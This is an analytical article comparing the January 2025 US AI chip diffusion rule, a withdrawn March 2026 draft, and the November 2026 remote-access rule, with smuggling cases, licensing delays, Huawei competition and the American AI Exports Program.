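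The rule first sorted exports by destination. The most favoured group was the United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS chose countries whose governments had measures against diversion and whose firms it expected to use AI in ways that served American and allied interests. A company located and headquartered in these countries could receive any number of chips without a licence.

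In return, the owner of the chips had to sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass them to a prohibited user or a company from outside the group, and not to rent such a company enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models. So even among allies, the rule's restrictions depended partly on who would use the chips.

At the other extreme, BIS left its strict controls unchanged for Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. Every other country, including Portugal, Poland, India and Saudi Arabia, fell in a middle group, where the treatment of a purchase depended on its size.

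A small buyer in the middle group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 450 GB300s, without a licence. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, this exception still required a certification, and the seller had to notify BIS of shipments of 3.2 million TPP or more. A full GB300 rack has about 4.3 million TPP, so nearly every seller of complete racks would have had to give notice.

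A larger buyer needed a licence, and BIS planned to grant licences only up to a fixed total for each country. This allocation was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. The White House compared it to 50,000 advanced chips of the time, but it equals only about 13,200 GB300s. A government could double its country's allocation by signing an agreement with the United States on protecting the technology.

All the licensed buyers in a country drew on the same allocation, so one company's order could use up what another was counting on. A company could escape this by becoming a validated end user, the approved status that the March draft's preclearance resembled. The Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters that chips for approved companies would not count against the country's total. The rule offered two versions of the status:

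- **National approval** was open to companies from any country not under embargo. Each got its own limit in the host country, which the White House put at 320,000 of the chips of the time over two years, or about 84,000 GB300s.
- **Universal approval** was open only to companies from the United States and the close allies. It had no fixed number. The company could place up to 7 per cent of its total AI computing power in any one middle-group country, and up to 25 per cent outside the allied group altogether.

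The table sets these limits beside the lines in the March draft, at 60,000 TPP per GB300.

| Limit or threshold | Rule | TPP | GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small buyer in one year, without a licence | January 2025 | 26.9 million | 450 |
| End of the lightest treatment | March draft | 60 million | 1,000 |
| All licensed buyers in one country, 2025 to 2027 | January 2025 | 790 million | 13,200 |
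| The same, doubled by a government agreement | January 2025 | 1.58 billion | 26,300 |
| One company with national approval, in one country | January 2025 | 5.1 billion | 84,000 |
| Reported limit for government assurances | March draft | 6 billion | 100,000 |
| Start of the top tier | March draft | 12 billion | 200,000 |

The figures for the largest buyers look similar, at 84,000 and 100,000, but they served different purposes. The January limits were ceilings, and a buyer that reached one could expect a refusal. Under the draft, purchases above each threshold would have faced stricter conditions, and no one reported a number of chips that BIS would have refused outright.

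The draft also had no reported limit on a country's total. Suppose 40 companies in Portugal each bought 900 GB300s, or 36,000 in all. Under the January rule, each would have needed a licence, and their combined purchases would have exceeded even the doubled allocation. The draft could have given each company the lightest treatment. If all 40 were fronts for a single buyer, the January rule would have limited how many chips that buyer could get, even if no one discovered the connection.

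### A close ally, a middle-group country and an embargoed one

Norway would have lost the most if the draft had replaced the January rule. Nscale's joint venture at Narvik could have bought its 52,000 GB300s under the January rule by signing a certificate. Under the draft, it would have had to meet the middle tier's conditions.

The 12,600 GB300s at Sines, in Portugal, have a TPP of about 756 million, which is 96 per cent of the country's allocation through 2027. If Nscale had bought them under an ordinary licence, another large data centre would have had to wait until Portugal signed an agreement with the United States. As a British company, Nscale could have avoided this through universal approval. Sines accounts for 6.6 per cent of the GPUs in the Microsoft contract, which would be just within the 7 per cent limit if Nscale owned all the GPUs in the contract and no others.

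The draft would have removed the allocation and treated Portugal the same as Norway. A Portuguese university that wanted 800 GB300s would also have gained from the larger exemption. But these are gains over a rule that BIS never enforced. Buyers in both countries would have been worse off than in early March 2026, when they needed no licence unless they had owners from China or another embargoed country.

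Neither text changed much for a buyer in China, since both left the existing restrictions on direct sales in place. But both could have made it harder for China to buy chips through a third country.

### From non-enforcement to repeal

The January rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but BIS gave exporters until 15 May to comply with most of it. In May, before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

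BIS could repeal the January rule only by publishing another rule, not by making an announcement of that kind. It did not publish one for 18 months, so the January rule stayed legally in effect, as GAO noted in 2026. A seller shipping to France without a licence was therefore ignoring a written requirement and relying on BIS's promise not to enforce it.

The gap also caused confusion about an older licence requirement, dating from November 2023, for buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country, wherever they operate. For the most powerful chips, the January rule had moved this requirement into its new worldwide one. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters began to ask whether the older one still applied. If it did not, a Chinese company's subsidiary in France might have been free to buy GB300s without a licence.

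The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, that the older requirement still applied. Its promise not to enforce covered only sales to companies without such a headquarters or parent. BIS added that, "until further notice", genuine data centre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had.

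The March draft would have dealt with this uncertainty sooner, because BIS had planned to use it to rescind parts of the January rule. Instead the uncertainty lasted until 19 November 2026, when a new rule formally removed most of the January text. Morrison Foerster point out that two pieces remain, a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the provision that extends American control to chips made abroad with American technology. Without that reach, a chip made in Taiwan could escape the rules.

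### The November 2026 rule

The November 2026 rule, now in force, addresses remote access to advanced chips, a gap that all the earlier controls left open. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* recounts that BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy a GB300 could therefore rent one in Malaysia or Norway. It is now disputed whether every such arrangement was lawful, because the November rule makes assertions about past deployments that Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

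The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of the gap by controlling the chips that a data centre uses to serve such customers. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million TPP. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) says the affected data centres are in embargoed countries, but the official text covers data centres "wherever located".

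If a data centre near Lyon with 5,000 GB300s rents 150 of them to a company from Shenzhen, it supplies 9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. Renting out 250 would supply 15 million, which is above it. A seller who knows of the larger rental must get a licence before shipping chips for it. If the data centre takes on the customer only after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator must apply for the licence. BIS will review applications case by case rather than refuse them by default.

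An operator cannot avoid the control by dividing the customer's work among several sites if they count as "linked data centers". Building American chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid it either. Export rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster explain that this exemption does not apply here. The rule does exempt commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

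The second part of the rule sorts exports by destination. It adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries already on BIS's lists. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these five countries higher than normal. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt there if the shipments are reported to BIS. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly.

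Microsoft can therefore receive chips in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The exemption does not cover the control on data centres, so Microsoft, like any other company, would need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP there to a Chinese company.

### Why 12 million TPP is so low

Twelve million TPP equals 200 GB300s at 60,000 TPP each, or fewer than three full racks. (It would equal 300 if BIS rated the chip by its 8-bit speed.) In H100s, it is about 760 chips. The draft's lowest threshold was five times that amount, and its highest was a thousand times that amount.

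The two numbers differ so much because they apply to different customers. Under the draft, an ordinary foreign buyer, such as a French university, would have faced closer scrutiny at 1,000 chips. Most such buyers are honest, and a threshold of 200 would have overwhelmed BIS with applications from laboratories. The November figure applies to customers who could not buy even one GB300 directly without a licence. It gives them an allowance of 12 million TPP, because a high allowance would have let them get around the purchase ban by renting.

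Another difference is that officials applying the draft would have looked at all the chips a buyer ordered, installed or owned, whereas the November threshold counts only the computing power that reaches the restricted customers. A data centre with 100,000 GB300s can rent 150 of them to a Chinese company without crossing the threshold, while a data centre with 300 crosses it by renting all of them to such a company.

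At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved, 200 GB300s could repeat the training of its V3 model in about eight months, compared with under seven weeks for 1,000. Eight months is slow for a company trying to keep up with the leading AI developers, but 200 chips are ample for training smaller models and for running finished ones.

TPP also measures speed, so it doesn't reflect how long a customer uses the chips. On a literal reading, a Chinese company that rented 2,000 GB300s for one week (336,000 GPU-hours) would be over the threshold, but one that rented 200 for a year (about 1.75 million GPU-hours) would not. A company might also rent 190 chips from each of ten unconnected providers. Training one model across all ten would be difficult with ordinary methods, but methods such as DiLoCo, which greatly reduce the traffic between groups of chips, could make it more practical.

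### Deadlines and first effects

BIS used an "interim final" rule, which took effect on publication, before the public could comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. A data centre that was already providing more than 12 million TPP to restricted customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions". Some shipments already on their way on 19 November have until 21 December to arrive.

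The market reacted quickly. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to a 5 December news summary (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). Nvidia reportedly told its partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold.

These reports cover little more than two weeks and come through a single research firm. One would expect a pause when sellers suddenly need licences and have not yet received any. The total also combines delays with cancellations, and a delayed contract may go ahead once BIS grants a licence. The cost will be easier to judge after the February deadline.

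China's Commerce Ministry objected at once, warning on 17 November of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### What remains of the March draft

The table compares how the three texts treat particular cases. Every row except the last assumes that the data centres buying chips do not supply significant computing power to restricted customers.

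| Case | January 2025 rule | March draft | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nscale's venture buys 52,000 GB300s for Norway | No licence, after a certificate | Preclearance, assurances and a licence | No licence |
| Nscale buys 12,600 for Portugal | A licence that nearly uses up the country's allocation, or company approval | Preclearance, assurances and a licence | No licence |
| A Malaysian company buys 5,000 for Malaysia | A licence counted against the country's allocation, or company approval | Preclearance, assurances and a licence | A licence |
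| An American company buys 5,000 for Malaysia | A licence or company approval | A licence; the other conditions are unclear | No licence, with regular reports |
| A Chinese company buys 5,000 for China | Refusal likely | Refusal likely | Refusal likely |
| A Chinese company rents 500 in Norway | Allowed, unless enough to train one of the most advanced models | No reported limit | A licence for the chips |

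The November 2026 rule drops the thresholds of 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips, along with the near-global licence requirement. An honest French or Portuguese company can again buy any number of GB300s without asking the US government for permission. The rule does not make exports conditional on preclearance, a promise from the host government, a site visit, a lock on linking chips or investment. Matching investment remains only in separate arrangements such as the one with the UAE.

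The November rule overlaps with the draft in some ways. The draft would have required exporters to monitor small installations, and the November rule requires reports on American companies' chips in the five added countries. Both address the possibility of someone assembling a large system from small parts, the draft through software and the November rule through its definition of linked data centres. Both also extend licensing to countries where BIS had not been enforcing it, though the November rule adds only five.

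Foreign governments still have a role, but a different one. Under the draft, a government would have made promises before its companies received chips. Now the United States will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. Governments that do not tolerate evasion do not have to negotiate, but Washington has no specific promises to hold them to.

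These similarities do not show that the November rule was developed from the draft. BIS wrote the draft, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the November rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Some of the shared ideas, such as checking a data centre's customers, were already in the validated end user programme of 2024.

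The new rule's reach could still expand towards the draft's. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the group of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. If Portugal became a route for smuggling, for example, the Secretary could add it to the group, and BIS could then require a licence for Nscale's next delivery to Sines, however few chips it contained.

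## The arguments over the tiers and the withdrawal of the draft

BIS never published its reasons for the tiers, but the reported conditions fit an argument with four premises:

- Smugglers are diverting American AI chips to China on a large scale.
- Licences show officials where chips go.
- A requirement covering every country leaves smugglers no unlicensed route.
- Large clusters matter most, so scrutiny should grow with the size of the purchase.

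Prosecutors have gathered a good deal of evidence for the claim about smuggling. Their cases give the rest of the argument less support.

### How much smuggling prosecutors have found

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments issued a joint statement on their enforcement record. Prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration for allegedly smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

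The case involving a Super Micro co-founder and $2.5 billion of servers probably accounts for most of that value. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the defendants allegedly used false shipping documents and sent repackaged servers to China in unmarked boxes.

Other cases are much smaller. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an alleged attempt to buy chips from a California company and send them to China through Thailand. According to The Daily Signal, the three defendants tried to order 750 servers, 600 of them with restricted chips, for about $170 million and named Thai companies as the buyers.

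The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, describes two more cases. In one, prosecutors accused a network of sending $160 million of Nvidia chips to China between October 2024 and May 2025. In the other, they accused four people of running a front company in Florida that received $4 million from Chinese firms.

None of these accounts gives sizes in GB300s, but the Thai order, at about $227,000 per server, allows a rough conversion. If each server held eight chips as fast as an H100, a common design, the buyers were paying about $108,000 for the computing power of one GB300. The table applies that price to the other cases.

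| Case | Value | Approximate size in GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Florida front company | $4 million | 40 |
| Thai order, restricted servers only | About $136 million | 1,300 |
| Network active in 2024 and 2025 | $160 million | 1,500 |
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion | 23,000 |

Even if the true numbers are four times these estimates, every case falls below 100,000 chips. The Florida purchases would have qualified for the draft's lightest treatment, and a smuggler could have split the orders in the next two rows to qualify too. Larger schemes may exist undetected, but nothing in these cases suggests that larger purchases are more likely to be smuggled.

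The top tier makes more sense as a response to a different worry, about who controls the largest clusters and how well they protect them. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Alper and Nellis that the rule could help address diversion to China and also "ensure a more secure buildout of the most powerful AI supercomputers".

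Size is also an imperfect guide to danger. The cluster that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model was equivalent to about 540 GB300s by total processing performance (TPP), or about 800 by speed at 8 bits, both below the draft's lowest threshold. The leading developers now use far larger clusters, so a foreign site with 200,000 chips deserves attention whoever owns it. But even a few thousand smuggled chips would be valuable to a Chinese developer that cannot buy them legally.

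### Megaspeed and what a licence shows

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from Nvidia chips, is the best test of whether officials would have learned more by requiring licences. It became an official Nvidia partner in 2023 and bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over about two years, according to *The powerful figures caught up in the Nvidia scandal* (Bragg, 2026). Sellers generally did not need a licence to supply a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia unless the buyer had a Chinese parent company.

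The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, Evertiq reports, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. Under a worldwide licence requirement, BIS would already have had an application for each licensed sale, naming the buyer, the destination and the quantity, and could have asked about Megaspeed's customers before the chips shipped.

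The sales may have continued. Bloomberg found Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s in November 2025, according to News Made Clear's *US says Megaspeed chip inquiry began after suspicious activity in 2024* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. The records do not show who supplied the chips. If the figure is right, one seller's refusal did not stop a purchase that would have fallen in the draft's middle tier. A licence requirement would have applied to every seller of these chips.

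But a licence records where a buyer promises to put its chips, and the chips can be moved later. On 13 November 2026 Malaysia's trade ministry was still working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed's local unit had re-exported any, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Singapore's police had been investigating suspected false declarations about server purchases since February 2025. Singapore has charged another executive over questionable purchases of 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Someone willing to lie to a server maker might also lie to BIS, although that would give American prosecutors another offence to charge.

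Knowing about a suspicious buyer does not guarantee quick action either. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report about the halted inquiry. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the pause to the Justice Department's request instead, though both explanations could be true. The two departments say that Justice now leads a criminal investigation.

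As of 11 November 2026, about two years after the inquiry began, no one had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia. Megaspeed says it runs a legitimate business and has hired a law firm to make a full inventory of its GPUs. In February 2026 Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence. The company may have kept all its chips where it said they were. A licensing system with regular inspections could have established sooner whether it did.

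### Routes a worldwide requirement would leave open

The Thai order shows why BIS might have wanted to cover every country. A genuine sale to a Thai company needed no licence, so the defendants allegedly used the names of Thai companies. The November 2026 rule closed that gap for Thailand and four other countries, but smugglers can switch to a country outside the group. When BIS adds countries one by one, it usually acts after someone has smuggled chips through them.

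A worldwide licence requirement would still not cover purchases inside the United States. FDD points out that Chinese firms operating there can freely buy advanced chips, because a domestic sale is not an export. Taking the chips out of the country would then mean breaking the law, but smugglers have done so where licence requirements already applied. In a case involving the company Hao Global, the Justice Department said that participants falsified shipping papers and disguised the goods to send GPUs to mainland China, Hong Kong and other places, with more than $50 million in funding from China. Extending the licence requirement to Norway would not have stopped those shipments.

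The requirement would therefore have closed off some routes and burdened every honest buyer. The intermediate stops in the cases above are in Asia, while the draft would also have covered France, Norway and Portugal. Smugglers might have moved to Europe once the Asian routes closed, but BIS could have started with the countries where it had evidence of diversion and kept the power to add others quickly, as it did in November.

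### Allies, investment and "diffusion 2.0"

Khan supported the security aim but called the licence requirements "overly broad". Khan told Reuters that applying them globally raised the concern that the administration wanted leverage in negotiations with allies. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the brokerage Bernstein, similarly feared that Washington would link chip licences to trade talks.

An ally asked to invest in the United States would have had reason to doubt that security was the draft rule's only purpose, since a country can keep its chips secure without investing there. Alper and Nellis wrote that the proposal would give the administration "ample leverage" to negotiate investments in the United States. Axios reported that Trump saw chip exports as a bargaining tool and would probably want some control over how many chips each country received. The Commerce Department was discussing how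 to formalise its approach to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, both of which had promised to invest.

Leverage can also serve security. If a government ignored smuggling through its ports, Washington could withhold licences until it acted, which would give a buyer's government a reason to cooperate before the first delivery. But this argument is strongest for countries where smuggling is a real risk. It hardly justifies making a careful Norwegian buyer wait while two governments argue about tariffs. BIS could have reduced this concern by publishing security standards and promising to approve any buyer that met them, but neither Bloomberg nor Reuters is known to have reported such a promise.

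An industry source, speaking to Axios, criticized the draft as "diffusion 2.0", meaning a second version of the January 2025 rule. The Commerce Department answered on X that it would not return to that rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous".

The comparison was partly fair. Both texts would have covered almost every country, but the draft had no reported equivalent of the January rule's fixed allocations. In April 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association objected to those allocations and to the exclusion of NATO members such as Poland from the group of close allies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule*. The draft would have addressed both complaints, but it would have put Poland on equal terms with allies such as Norway and France mainly by treating those allies as strictly as Poland.

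### The cost of waiting for a licence

Without fixed limits, the draft's effect on honest buyers would have depended on how fast BIS granted licences and on what terms. A Dutch company that got a single licence in three weeks for two years of deliveries might barely have noticed the rule. The same company could have lost customers if each delivery needed a separate application and round of questions.

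BIS handled about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average to process each one. At that pace, about 5,200 are pending at any time. No one has published an estimate of how many more applications the draft would have caused. As an illustration, if it added 3,000 a year and BIS could decide no more than 30,500, the backlog would grow by 3,000 a year and the wait would lengthen by about five weeks each year.

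A 62-day delay could cost the owner of a data centre with 60,000 GB300s about $86 million. This assumes that the whole site would stand idle, that it would cost about $6.3 billion, based on Foxconn's estimate of $47 billion per gigawatt, and that the cost of capital is 8 per cent a year. A company that applied while the building was still under construction could avoid most of that loss. Political delays are harder to plan around. After the UAE agreement of May 2025, the first approvals took about four months and G42's took six.

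The evidence on BIS's capacity is mixed. In its April 2025 comments, the chip industry doubted that BIS had the resources to run the January rule, and the administration had just decided to cut the bureau's budget by 10.5 per cent. BIS has since expanded its enforcement staff, but this will not necessarily speed up licensing. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, finds that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. That could make it harder for a first-time applicant, such as a university, to find out what BIS wants.

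Complaints about delay continued in 2026. In August the US-China Business Council published a short survey of its members, many of whom reported long waits for licences to sell to China. Khalid (2026) reports in *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* that 82 per cent of the firms with products stuck in review said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. These answers are a poor guide to what a data centre in Portugal would do, because the firms want faster licences and were describing many kinds of goods in the market where Chinese suppliers are strongest.

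### Could buyers have turned to Huawei?

Huawei is the leading Chinese maker of AI chips and the most obvious alternative supplier. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, mostly for customers in China. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C model in 2026, though actual output may have differed.

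These chips are much slower than a GB300. Huawei rates the 910C at about 800 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which makes its TPP about 12,800. By that measure, all 600,000 chips would equal about 128,000 GB300s, fewer than in a single purchase at the draft's top threshold. If Chinese companies wanted most of them, Huawei could not have supplied many large data centres abroad.

Huawei could still have won smaller customers. The Semiconductor Industry Association argued in 2025 that caps would push some buyers towards foreign suppliers even when their technology was worse, and that foreign cloud companies were already expanding in emerging markets. A long wait for US chips could have the same effect. A telecoms company that wanted the computing power of 1,000 GB300s would need about 4,700 of Huawei's chips, which is a plausible export order. The company might accept slower chips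 that arrived on time, then train its engineers on Huawei's software and keep buying from Huawei.

The risk was therefore greatest for buyers just above the lowest threshold, especially in countries with good relations with China. The supply of chips gave Washington a strong bargaining position with the largest buyers in 2026. A permanent rule would have had to allow for Huawei's growth, because a condition that buyers accept when they have no alternative may drive them away a few years later.

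### How the draft was withdrawn

A White House official had criticised the draft when it leaked, and the results of other agencies' review were due on Thursday 12 March, according to Axios. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft the next day. OMB's notice gave no reason for the withdrawal, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), and a US official told Freifeld of Reuters that the rule "was always a draft".

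The documents and statements establish the dates and show that someone in the White House opposed the draft, but they do not show who decided to withdraw it or why. A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected differing views within the administration on how to achieve global AI supremacy while dealing with national security concerns. That fits the public criticism from the White House, but it was the former official's interpretation, without any claim to have seen the decision being made.

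The withdrawal came a day after other agencies' review was due, which suggests that their comments played a part, but no one has published those comments. Industry complaints and the leak may also have contributed. The White House may have agreed with much of the security case but preferred to bargain with one country at a time, because a general rule would have limited its freedom to make deals. This explanation would fit Trump's reported view of chips as a bargaining tool, but there is no direct evidence for it.

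The official statement did not rule out a revised version. In *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), Chemical Facility Security News expected BIS to send one back "sooner rather than later" because the AI Action Plan was important to the administration. The next broad rule on chip exports came eight months later and did not include the purchase-size tiers.

### The American AI Exports Program

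On Monday 16 March, three days after the withdrawal, the Commerce Department invited American companies to form consortia and propose packages of AI technology for export. The department presented this as a further step in the American AI Exports Program (*Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026). The programme's legal basis was an executive order of July 2025, so it did not begin as a replacement for the draft.

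A "full-stack" package combines the main things a customer needs to use AI, including chips, data storage, models, security and applications. Kim (2026), in *US to Seek ‘Full-Stack’ AI Export Package Proposals From April 1*, reports that the department would accept proposals for 90 days. The Commerce Department said that approved packages could receive several kinds of help:

- support from American officials in talks with foreign governments
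- promotion at official events
- easier access to federal financing
- priority in dealing with export control officials over particular sales

The programme selects sellers, but foreign buyers could also benefit. The Commerce Department described the packages as a "menu" that its representatives would offer around the world. A ministry that wanted an AI system for its hospitals could choose a ready-made package, perhaps with American credit, instead of finding separate suppliers for the chips, models and security. Companies can also form a consortium for a single deal and include only the parts that deal requires.

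By 6 July the department had received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration (2026), which runs the programme. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times as many as expected. Officials also warned that the Commerce and State Departments had too few staff for their growing work promoting trade.

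In November the department chose its first 33 consortia, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that the programme is now called American SI Exports. Applications for consortia built around a specific deal were due to open on 30 November, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026).

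These figures count applications and consortia, so they do not show whether the programme has increased exports. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June that the programme could become a way to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. Microsoft had large data centre projects abroad before it was selected. A fair test would be whether the financing and diplomatic support bring in buyers who would otherwise have chosen another supplier or gone without.

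Foreign buyers can ignore the programme, so analysts at Fudan University overstated its effect when they described it as part of a move towards a global licensing system in which countries might depend on White House approval to build their digital infrastructure. A French company doesn't need a licence to buy GB300s, so it gains nothing from priority in licence reviews. Priority is more useful to a Malaysian company, which has needed a licence since November. If the March draft had taken effect, priority would have been useful almost everywhere, and buyers in a hurry would have had a reason to choose an approved American package over chips alone.
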